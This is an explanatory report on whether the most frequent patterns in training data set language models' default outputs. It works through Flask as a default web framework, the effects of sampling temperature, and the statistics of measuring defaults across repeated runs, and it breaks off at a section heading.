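# Do the most frequent training patterns determine what language models produce by default?

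## What a language model's default is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many requests leave part of the answer open. For example, someone might ask for a program without naming a programming language, or for a web page without mentioning colours. The same model tends to make the same choice each time, and the choice it makes most often when the prompt leaves it open is its default. A popular explanation is that defaults are simply whatever the training data contain most of. This report examines how far that explanation holds, mainly for models that write code.

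The running example is a request to write the initial code for a web server in Python. A Python programmer would normally start from a framework, a library that handles the routine parts of answering web requests, such as Flask, FastAPI or Django. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) sent eight models the prompt "Write the initial python code for a backend API web server." 100 times each, every time in a fresh session with no other instructions. Flask appeared in 88% of the answers. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask. All eight models came out between 2022 and 2024, and later ones may well answer differently.

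Flask has also been human programmers' default for small and medium Python web applications since 2010, according to *Flama* (2026), a paper that presents a competing framework. Because programmers and models share this default, it is natural to suspect that the models learned it from their training data.

This default matters because many people now accept the model's choices without checking them. Twist and colleagues point out that users who cannot judge which programming language suits a task often leave the decision to the model. A coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) also installs whatever it picks. After testing one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, the research company Amplifying wrote that the tool the agent picks is the one that ends up in the released product.

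### How a model comes to write "flask"

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word takes several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) notes that all language models involve some form of sampling.

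Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has reached the word "from" at the top of a Python file, and that the model gives "flask" a probability of 0.85, "fastapi" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Out of 100 runs, about 85 will import Flask. Once the line reads "from flask import", nearly every later token follows suit, because code that starts in Flask and carries on in FastAPI hardly exists. So a single draw can settle the framework for the whole program. (Often the choice falls even earlier, in an opening sentence like "Here is a simple Flask server".)

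The options a language model doesn't sample remain available to it. The writing tool in *Most Language Models can be Poets too* removes tokens from the vocabulary before each one is sampled, such as every form of the verb "to be", and the text stays coherent under a remarkable number of these filters. A model that nearly always uses Flask may be perfectly able to use another framework.

Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the software draws a token. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower values give more probability to the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. At 0, the software should always choose the most likely token. In a side experiment, Twist and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 for two models on five programming tasks that named no language. The most-used language for each task stayed the same at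 every temperature, though one model used more alternatives at the highest setting. Even at 0, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a high-performance web server in JavaScript 73% of the time and in Python 27%.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the web-server request, it might well go on to a second exercise, as if the request came from a list of homework problems. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, then raising the probability of answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

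All eight models in the Flask experiment had gone through post-training, so the 88% does not directly reflect what was in any model's corpus. Twist and colleagues face the same problem with Python, which their models used far more than its share of public GitHub code would suggest. They suspect that developers either add extra Python to the corpus or encourage it in post-training, but they cannot tell which from their data.

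The prior is the set of probabilities that a trained model gives to the possible outputs before the prompt contains anything that favours one of them. The peak, or mode, is the option with the highest probability in a given distribution. One observes a default by running the model many times, and with enough runs it shows where the peak is.

A model's default depends on how the options are defined. Two answers can differ in every comment and variable name and still both count as Flask, so one framework can have a very high probability even when every individual text has a tiny one. Sometimes it is also debatable which options belong on the list. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects and found that the most common single label was home-made code, which a list of only commercial services would have left out.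 For example, when asked to add feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), the agent wrote its own small system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service for the purpose.

### Three degrees of "unconstrained"

People use the word "unconstrained" for quite different situations, and the peak in one of them need not be the peak in another.

In the extreme case, the model gets no prompt at all, and its distribution would range over every text it can write, from recipes to court rulings. This is mostly an idealisation, since the software has to feed in something, if only a special token that marks the start of a text. A base model's distribution would probably resemble the make-up of its training corpus, with Flask a minute part of it and a peak at some opening that a great many documents share, perhaps a licence notice.

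A near-empty prompt, such as a start token, a comma, or "Let's break this down," names no topic or task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 36 such prompts to sixteen post-trained models from four families, collected 256,000 outputs, and had one of the models label each output by topic. The most common topics differed by family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. The largest topic for Meta's Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. Alibaba's Qwen models produced a conspicuous number of multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou guess that these come from exam material in the training data.

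A peak at this level is a poor guide to ordinary use. Within programming, the main subject for Llama and Qwen was Python, but DeepSeek's models leaned towards Fortran, which is unlikely to be the most common language in any modern corpus. Yet an older DeepSeek model in the study by Twist and colleagues used Python for 96% of ordinary programming tasks. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but it is still a reason not to infer a DeepSeek model's everyday language choice from its response to a comma.

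Near-empty prompts also influence what a model writes about. In the same experiment, mathematics and programming were the most common topics, or close to it, after openings like "Actually," and bare punctuation. Academic openings such as "This article presents" brought more medicine and biology, plausibly because the phrase sounds like the abstract of a scientific paper. The same words can also produce a different distribution of outputs depending on whether they are placed in a chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message begins and ends. Kwon and Zou left the template out. When it was included, a prompt like "Let's think step by step." mostly drew a short question about what the user wanted to think through.

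The web-server request is far more constrained than any of this. It fixes the language, the kind of program and the stage of the project, but leaves the framework open. Repeating it measures the distribution over frameworks given everything else in the request. Even this request is not entirely neutral, because the words "backend API" may push the model slightly towards a framework with "API" in its name.

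A model's default can change with the request. When Twist and colleagues asked for a high-performance server that could handle many simultaneous requests, without naming a language, five of the eight models chose JavaScript most often, although all eight used Python for about 90% or more of their benchmark tasks. The claim that a model defaults to Python is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of request.

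Existing code in a project can shift the distribution further than any wording. In an example from Amplifying's *FastAPI*, a page of results for that framework, Claude Code was asked to "set up the API layer for this project" in a Python project that already used FastAPI, and it stayed with FastAPI. That choice was sensible, but it provides almost no information about the prior. Across different kinds of project, Claude Code chose TanStack Query, a JavaScript library, most often in the same category, with 47 of 119 choices against 42 for FastAPI. Because these results are pooled, TanStack Query's lead does not make it Claude Code's default for a Python server.

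Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026) makes a related complaint about posts that conclude a model prefers React because it answered "React" when asked for a web framework in a fresh chat. Whether a model has preferences is a separate question from which output it is most likely to produce. But the paper rightly points out that an empty chat window is one context among many, and probably not the one in which most code gets written.

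### The frequency account, strong and weak

People usually explain a language model's defaults by frequency. Amplifying states that models "drift toward whatever is most common in the training data". This explanation, the frequency account, has a stronger and a weaker version, which are easy to confuse.

The strong form holds that a model's default is the pattern most frequent in its training data. This has to mean frequency among texts that resemble the prompt, or conditional frequency, rather than frequency over the whole corpus. NumPy, a library for numerical work, very likely appears in far more Python files than the web framework Flask, but a user who asks for a web server needs something like Flask.

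That revision could make the account impossible to disprove, because "resemble" is vague enough to fit any result. If models choose FastAPI most often, for example, someone could say that the relevant texts were recent tutorials about APIs. A fair test requires choosing the comparison texts before seeing the outputs.

One well-measured counterexample would refute the strong form as a general claim. For example, a model might write FastAPI by default even though its training corpus is open to inspection and Flask is the most common framework in the corpus's web-server code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like a candidate, but without its corpus, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Flask was the most common framework there.

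Disagreement between models also suggests that defaults don't simply follow the most frequent pattern in public code, since one shared stock of code can't have two most frequent patterns for the same task. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models programming tasks that required an outside service available from several providers. Ten of the models had ties to one of those providers, and six of the ten chose their own provider's services significantly more often than the three models without ties did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. On one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's.

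This counts against the view that shared public code determines the defaults of all models, but it doesn't refute the strong form. Amazon may train on more of its own documentation than others do, so its models could still be reproducing the most frequent pattern in their own training data. Post-training could also explain the result.

Changes in defaults over time raise a similar difficulty. Amplifying reports that coding agents have moved from Prisma to Drizzle, a newer library that also connects programs to databases, as their training data became more recent. Prisma would presumably still be ahead in an all-time count. If frequency explains the switch, it must be frequency in a recent or more heavily weighted part of the data.

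The weak form claims only that, other things equal, the more often a pattern occurs in training, the more likely the model is to produce it. A mismatch like the one between Flask and FastAPI doesn't count against this claim, since something else may have outweighed frequency. A direct test would be to train two models identically, except that one corpus contains ten times as many FastAPI servers. If the model trained on that corpus were no more likely to use FastAPI in its answers, that would be evidence against the weak form. A less direct test would take many open choices and check whether the model's probabilities are related at all to counts in a published corpus. Finding no relation would be surprising in a base model, which is trained only to match its predictions to such a corpus, but less surprising after post-training.

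The Flask result fits both forms, but it also fits explanations that have little to do with frequency. *Flama* notes that Flask is minimal by design, and a short program is a reasonable answer to a request for "initial" code however often Flask occurs in the corpus. Repeating the prompt would not separate these explanations. Researchers would need to count how often Flask occurs in the training data, and developers rarely disclose which code they trained on.

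## From frequency in the training data to probability in the output

A base model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its training data because of how training scores its predictions, not because it is instructed to pick the most common option. The argument below applies to base models, since post-training with rewards optimizes for high reward and doesn't necessarily preserve the proportions found in a corpus.

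### Why next-token training copies frequencies

Suppose many documents in a corpus open with the same request for a Python web server, and 50% of them continue with Flask, 30% with FastAPI and 20% with Django. (These shares are invented, as are any figures below without a source.) Let x be the text so far and y a possible continuation. p(y|x) is the share of y among the continuations of x in the data, and q(y|x) is the probability the model gives y after x.

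For each document, the training software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the continuation actually in the document. The average of this loss over all the documents is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x)$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the three frameworks 50%, 30% and 20% has an average loss of 1.03. Equal probabilities raise the loss to 1.10, and 80%, 15% and 5% raise it to 1.28. Flask is the best single guess, but a model that gives Flask 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 2.31, because in half of the documents the model gives only 1% to the framework that comes next.

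The general result follows from splitting the cross-entropy into two parts, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) does:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the continuation is and does not depend on the model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data.

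The individual training steps lead to the same place. A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When a document continues with Flask, the update pushes Flask's score up in proportion to 1 − q, where q is Flask's current probability. When a document continues with something else, the update pushes Flask's score down in proportion to q. If Flask follows with frequency p, the average push is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. So the score rises while Flask's probability is below its share, falls while it is above, and settles when the two match. (In a real network the scores can't move independently, because they all depend on the same weights.)

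All of this describes the best possible model. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove that the minimum is unique but add that no one can expect to reach it in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a base model identical to its training distribution would need a prohibitively large amount of data. Capacity is another obstacle, because most networks compress the preceding text into a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues show that even the best fit then guarantees only that certain weighted sums of the token probabilities match the data, so individual probabilities can be wrong.

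The proof also covers only contexts that occur in the training text. If a user's request does not occur there, the model's probabilities depend on how it generalises from other text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the related point that probabilities reflecting training frequencies are reliable for a task only if the training data represent that task.

Small experiments suggest that models can favor a more frequent answer even when it is false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models learned from mathematics problems with conflicting answers. When 60% of the answers followed one consistent false system and 40% were correct, the models gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of test pairs. When 80% were false, they did so in 90%. A model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would presumably have favored the more common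 answer in almost every pair, so these models followed frequency only roughly.

### Frequency given the request

The shares in this argument are conditional frequencies, which can differ enormously from counts over the whole corpus.

A library can be rare in the training data and still be the model's default for a given request. Suppose a corpus has 10 million Python files, of which 3 million import NumPy and 5,000 import Biopython, a library for biological data. Of the 4,000 files that open with a comment about reading a FASTA file, a text format for DNA and protein sequences, 2,600 import Biopython, 500 import NumPy and 900 import neither. Biopython therefore appears in 0.05% of all files but in 65% of the files with that comment, while NumPy drops from 30% to 12.5%. During training, the model predicts the import line with the comment already in its context, so the loss pushes it towards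 giving Biopython a probability of 65% there.

Real corpora are messier, because long contexts hardly ever repeat word for word. A model has to pool evidence from contexts that are merely similar, and its training determines which ones it treats as similar. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare language models to n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting what followed the same few preceding words. They also explain why nobody can simply count conditional frequencies across a whole corpus: most long contexts are too rare to give reliable estimates. (The relevant counts are also those of the text as the model meets it in training, after developers have removed duplicates and repeated some sources.)

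Kim and colleagues therefore used a cruder measure, the frequencies of single words. They trained models from scratch on several web corpora and compared each corpus's word frequencies with those of standard test questions. On all eight tests they plotted, their largest model, with 3.36 billion parameters, was more accurate when trained on the corpus whose word frequencies were closer to the test's. Nearly every word in the tests occurred in every corpus, so the difference was in how often the words occurred.

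In a second experiment, they filtered one corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven chosen tests, keeping the amount of training text fixed. Accuracy on those seven tests rose almost linearly as the match got closer, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. This would be expected if the frequencies that matter are those in text resembling the task. However, it is only indirect evidence about what models produce by default, because answering test questions correctly is quite different from choosing between two acceptable frameworks.

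### What temperature does to the shares

Even if a model has learned the shares perfectly, its outputs may not show them, because most software samples at a temperature other than 1. For a choice that takes a single token, temperature T changes the probabilities according to

$$q_T(y) \propto q(y)^{1/T}$$

The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 66%, 24% and 11%.

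| Temperature | Flask | FastAPI | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Rounding makes the row for 0.5 add up to 101%.)

The modal share, the fraction of runs in which the most common option appears, depends on the temperature as well as on the model. So if Flask appears in 87% of this model's answers at T = 0.25, that doesn't mean 87% of the relevant training text uses Flask.

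The order of the options stays the same in every row. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that temperature multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between any two probabilities by the same factor, so it can't move the second option into first place.

That guarantee doesn't hold when a choice takes several tokens, because the software applies temperature to each token separately. Suppose programs start with "from flask" 40% of the time, "import fastapi" 32% and "import django" 28%. Flask is the most common framework, but "import" is the most common first word, at 60%. At temperature 0 the software picks "import", then "fastapi", and never uses Flask.

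| How the software samples | Flask | FastAPI | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5, applied to each token | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Temperature towards 0, applied to each token | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whole openings squared and rescaled | 47% | 30% | 23% |

The last row shows what would happen if the software could sharpen complete openings instead of single tokens. Flask would then keep its lead.

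The example adapts one from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which calls it a common misconception that the two kinds of sharpening are the same. Temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. Sharpening whole texts raises each text's probability to the power first, then adds the results, which favours a token that leads to one very likely text over a token that leads to several less likely ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes the same limitation of temperature, which rescales one token at a time without accounting for how that token affects the likelihood of later ones.

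Lowering the temperature for each token and sharpening the distribution over whole answers can produce different shares, even when both favor the same answer. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the less likely token make up 40% of the model's distribution. Their share falls to 30.8% when each token is sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and to 21.3% when the sharpening applies to whole answers.

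Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the problem because it leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so sampling one token at a time produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

How often temperature reverses a default in practice has to be measured. Twist and colleagues saw no reversals in their small side experiment. Reversals seem most likely where two options are close in probability and one of them shares its opening words with a third.

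The single most probable text also may not use the most probable framework. Suppose Flask's 50% is spread over thousands of differently worded programs, while Django's 20% is all one starter file that programmers copy unchanged. The Django file is then the most probable text, even though a randomly drawn program is much more likely to use Flask than Django.

### How an early token commits the rest

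Conditional frequency also explains why a program that starts in Flask rarely changes framework halfway. Before the import line, the relevant frequency is Flask's 50% share of the text that follows similar requests. After "from flask import", it is Flask's share of the text that also follows that line, which is close to 100%.

If each of the 300 tokens after that line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a switch to another framework, only about 3% of the programs that begin in Flask would switch. If a user starts the answer with "from fastapi import", the same model should continue in FastAPI, even if it would otherwise have used Flask.

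The commitment can also build up over several words. If 60% of answers open with "Here is a minimal server" and 40% with "Here is a production-ready server", and Flask follows the first opening 80% of the time and the second 25%, then Flask appears in an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 58% of answers. But by the time the model reaches the import line, Flask's probability is either 80% or 25%, depending on the opening. The token probabilities at the import line of a single answer don't show how likely each opening was.

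Karan and Du mention a similar effect in reasoning, where a small number of "pivotal tokens" strongly influence whether the final answer is correct. The mechanism is much the same in an open choice between frameworks, though there may be no wrong answer.

### How closely trained models match known frequencies

Nobody knows the true conditional frequencies of ordinary text, so it is hard to tell how far a model departs from them. Skobelev and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing languages. The first has 1,024 tokens, and a fixed formula determines the probabilities for the next token from the previous 16, so the researchers knew the correct distribution in every context. They also designed the language so that a small GPT model (the kind of network behind most current language models) could represent it exactly, which rules out limited capacity as an explanation for errors.

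They trained 10,000 models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes from 32,000 to a million sequences. Each model had its own random starting weights and its own sample of the language. They then repeated this with a second language, using larger models they had first trained to favour 32 common tokens.

Their measure starts from the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws in the same context give the same token, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities. For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by that of the language. A ratio of 1 means the model is exactly as concentrated as the language, a higher ratio means it is more concentrated, and a lower ratio means it is less concentrated. In the worked example above, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the collision probability from 0.38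 to 0.50, which gives a ratio of about 1.3.

In the first language, the models started from random weights, with their probability spread widely over the vocabulary. After training on the smallest samples, their probability was still more spread out than the language's, but over most of the range of sample sizes it was more concentrated on average. In the second language, the models started with a ratio of about 5.2, and after training on 500 sequences it was still about 4.5. In both languages, more data brought the models closer to the target. The two set-ups also differ in language, vocabulary and model size, so the contrast can't be attributed to the starting point alone.

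Skobelev and colleagues break the ratio's average deviation from 1 into three parts. The first is variation between models trained on different samples, and the second is the square of the average error. Both can only raise the ratio. The third is positive if the average error adds probability to tokens that are already common in the language, and negative if it takes probability away from them. It is negative for a model that still spreads its probability too evenly, because such a model gives common tokens too little. With the smallest samples in the first language, this third part outweighed the other two.

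Variation raises the ratio for a reason that a simple count makes clear. Suppose three options are equally likely and a model estimates their shares from six examples. It might see four of one and one of each of the others. The collision probability of that estimate is 0.5, against a true value of 0.33. Another sample might favour a different option, but almost every sample favours something. For estimates made by counting, the average ratio is exactly

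$$1 + \frac{N-1}{n}$$

where n is the number of examples and N, the inverse of the true collision probability, is the effective number of options. Here that gives 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33. With 600 examples it would be 1.003.

This matters for the frequency account because a model could acquire a default by accident. Programmers might use three libraries equally often for some unusual task, but a model trained on only a handful of examples would still tend to favour one. The formula doesn't apply exactly to neural networks, which share what they learn across contexts, but accidental defaults should be more likely for rare requests than for common ones such as a Python web server.

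Other work finds that models spread probability too widely. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) also uses artificial languages with known probabilities. It finds that, among contexts that occur equally often in training, the more options a context allows, the more probability the model gives to tokens that should never follow it. As a result, the model's outputs have more entropy than the language.

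The two results are compatible because the collision probability depends mostly on the most likely options, while entropy is much more sensitive to a long tail of unlikely ones. Suppose the true distribution gives ten options 10% each. A model might give one of them 25%, split 65% among the other nine, and spread the remaining 10% over a thousand wrong tokens. Its collision ratio would be about 1.1, and its entropy would be higher than the true distribution's.

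Real base models show the same excess of entropy, and it grows as they generate more text. In training, the context is always real text, but in use it includes the model's own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The entropy per token rose steadily over the length of an output, while the models' average loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

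Cao and colleagues estimate that making a model ten times larger roughly halves its error when it completes solutions to programming problems, but reduces its error on Wikipedia articles and stories by only about a tenth. They suggest that rare tokens derail a model, and code has fewer of them. So the copying argument should hold better for large code models than for models that write fiction, although the evidence for code comes from a single dataset.

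Skobelev and colleagues also tried their method on real programs. They had four small post-trained models each write 32 Python solutions to each of about 2,600 competition problems, then compared how structurally similar those solutions were to one another with how similar accepted human solutions were. Two of the models produced more varied solutions than the human programmers, and two produced less varied ones. Further training on the human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. Comparisons between the models are uncertain because they ran with different default settings and the measure leaves out programs with syntax errors.

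A collision ratio of 1 still doesn't show that the model's most probable option is the most frequent one in the data. If the data contain 50% Flask and 30% FastAPI, a model that swaps the two shares has the same collision probability as the data but defaults to FastAPI.

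## Measuring a default across repeated runs

To find a model's default, a researcher has to run the model many times on requests that leave the same choice open and count how many outputs use each option. The harder parts are keeping the runs comparable and working out how much a given number of them can establish.

### Setting up the runs

A researcher may want to know which framework a model uses by default for the interactive part of a website, where the usual candidates are React, Vue and Svelte. The prompt should specify everything else, such as the programming language and the kind of page, without naming any of the candidates. Twist and colleagues took tasks from a published set of Python problems and dropped every task whose description mentioned a library used in its reference solution, which left 525.

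Researchers should test several paraphrases of a prompt, because a small change in wording can change the result substantially. When Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked language models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond and 27% were sapphire. When 44 models were asked to name "a precious stone" instead, 88% of the answers were diamond. In their survey of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati wrote five phrasings for each kind of tool, ranging from plain instructions ("add user authentication") to requests for advice, and reported that the agent's choice was, on average, 76% stable across phrasings.

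Each run needs a fresh session, since a framework named in one answer would otherwise be part of the context for the next. With a coding agent, the project files also need to be reset. Ong and Vikati restored them to their original state between prompts so that a package installed in one run couldn't influence the next.

The researcher should also record the date, the temperature, any system prompt (instructions that an application places before the user's message) and the exact version of the model. The stated version may be wrong if a third party supplies the model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had models count repeated letters in sequences of increasing length, and found that each model's mistakes were distinctive enough to identify it. They then ran the test on models from a reseller that advertised Claude, GPT and Grok. All eight Claude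 names they tested behaved like a single model, and the GPT and Grok names all matched one small OpenAI model. The reseller's operator later confirmed this.

Researchers should set the rules for sorting outputs before looking at the outputs. For code, the import lines are usually the best evidence, but one program can import several candidates. When Twist and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to start a deep-learning project, 82% of its answers used scikit-learn, 75% TensorFlow and 25% PyTorch. These are valid usage rates, but they add up to 182% because some answers used more than one library. To report a single distribution over options, the researcher has to give each run one label, such as its main library, or treat "scikit-learn with TensorFlow" as a separate option.

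### Why one run is not enough

A model that uses React in a single run could have a 99% probability of using it, or a 35% probability. The same problem arises on tasks with a right answer. Dai and Fan asked for one count at each length, and they point out that a single wrong reply doesn't distinguish a model that always fails at that length from one that fails only occasionally.

It is tempting to set the temperature to 0 and treat the result as the model's real choice. But such a run, called a greedy run, removes exactly the information that a distribution contains. A model that gives React 98% and a model that gives React 34%, Vue 33% and Svelte 33% would both produce React, assuming that the framework's name is a single token. (If the choice takes several tokens, the greedy answer may not even be the most common one.)

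Averaging greedy (temperature 0) answers over many prompts can misstate how often a model gives an answer. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with two possible answers, where the probability of the first answer varies evenly between one-third and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the first answer appears two-thirds of the time on average. At temperature 0, the model always gives the first answer when its probability is above one-half, so it appears three-quarters of the time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the goal is to study the model at that lower temperature.

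Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer every time either. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The completions differed because of the way servers process requests in batches, and with software that removed this effect, all 1,000 were identical. When Dai and Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five runs at temperature 0, its right and wrong replies agreed across runs no more often than independent random draws would. Such variation may explain why GPT-4o-mini still split between JavaScript and Python at temperature 0 in the experiment by Twist and colleagues. It doesn't measure the model's distribution, however, because small numerical differences should matter mainly where two tokens are almost equally likely.

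### From counts to a modal share

Suppose 100 independent runs at temperature 1 give 73 answers with React, 15 with Vue and 12 with Svelte (these counts are invented). The modal share is 73%, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true share.

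The textbook 95% interval for an observed share p across n runs is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where strong defaults are. If every run uses React, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real test with 20 questions. Even with 100 simulated questions, the paper's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

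More data don't reliably solve the problem either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate that with 100 trials, the textbook interval contains the true share 95.2% of the time if that share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. The error jumps around because counts are whole numbers. For 40 trials or fewer they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, and for larger samples both remain good choices. The Wilson interval is

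$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the centre of the interval slightly towards 50%, and it leaves some width even when all the runs agree. SciPy, a common Python library, computes it.

| Runs that choose the option | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
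|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 73 of 100 | 64% to 82% | 64% to 81% |
| 730 of 1,000 | 70% to 76% | 70% to 76% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4% |

A model can give the same answer in three runs even if it uses something else more than half the time. An option that never appears in a sample may also not be very rare. If its true rate is 3%, the chance of missing it in 100 independent runs is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Twist and colleagues never saw the programming language Rust in 100 answers from each model to each of five project requests, but its true rate for any one model and request could still be about 3%.

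The interval also shows whether the runs have identified the default. In the React example they have, since even the lower limit is above 50%. But in Ong and Vikati's results for background jobs (work that a program does outside the user's view), BullMQ led Inngest by only 14 choices to 13 out of 55, with intervals of 16% to 38% and 14% to 36%. One more answer for Inngest would have tied them, so the lead is too small to establish BullMQ as the default.

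The modal share ignores how the remaining runs are distributed. Entropy takes them into account:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

For shares of 73%, 15% and 12%, the three terms are 0.33, 0.41 and 0.37, so the entropy is about 1.11 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of options of about 2.2, meaning the choices are as varied as an even split among 2.2 frameworks. With the modal share still at 73%, the effective number would be 1.8 if the other 27 runs had all used Vue and 4.4 if each had used a different framework.

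The effective number of options can also be calculated as the inverse of the collision probability. This gives a lower figure for the original React counts, 1.8, because it puts less weight on rare options. Either definition is valid, but a comparison between two models has to use the same one for both. The numbers of runs also have to be similar, since small samples miss rare options. For example, the entropy measured from eight runs can't exceed 3 bits, however varied the model's output is.

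### Paraphrases and clustering

The intervals above are valid only if every run is an independent draw from the distribution of interest. If the question is how a model responds to requests for a web page in general, 100 runs of five paraphrases don't meet that condition. Suppose each paraphrase gets 20 runs, and React appears in 20, 17, 15, 13 and 8 of them. The total is still 73, but much of the variation is between paraphrases, so five others might have given a noticeably different total.

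Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is roughly the share of the total variation that lies between groups. For the five counts above, it is about 0.2. The design effect then gives the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimate:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of runs per paraphrase. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. Dividing 100 by 4.8 gives about 21, so the 100 runs are worth only about 21 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 73% share then widens from 64–81% to roughly 52–87%.

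More runs of the same five paraphrases would hardly help. As m grows, the number of equivalent independent runs approaches but never exceeds 5/0.2, or 25. At the same correlation, 100 runs spread over 20 paraphrases would be equivalent to about 56 independent runs. When each run costs the same, writing more paraphrases is usually more useful than repeating existing ones, although a few repeats are necessary to estimate ρ.

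Miller makes the same point about ordinary tests of language models. Pooling several answers to one question as if they came from different questions gives a misleading standard error. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding the products of deviations within each group. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for this calculation on repeated answers.

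With only five paraphrases, the correction is also uncertain. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors gave confidence intervals with the wrong coverage when there were few data. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates the variation between groups directly. For a small study of defaults, the simplest precaution is to publish the count for each paraphrase, such as 20, 17, 15, 13 and 8, next to the total.

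Ong and Vikati report that Claude Code chose GitHub Actions, a service that tests and builds code automatically, in 152 of 162 classifiable answers (94%), with an interval of 89% to 97%. The plain Wilson formula, which treats answers as independent, gives the same interval, so their intervals appear to ignore clustering. The answers come from five phrasings repeated across several projects, models and runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. This hardly matters for a 94% share, but it could matter a good deal for tools at 30% or 40%.

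A researcher can also avoid the problem by asking about only one prompt. One hundred independent runs of that prompt give a sound interval for it, but they don't show what the model would do with another wording. The 88% figure for Flask has the same limitation.

### The One-Word Census as an instrument

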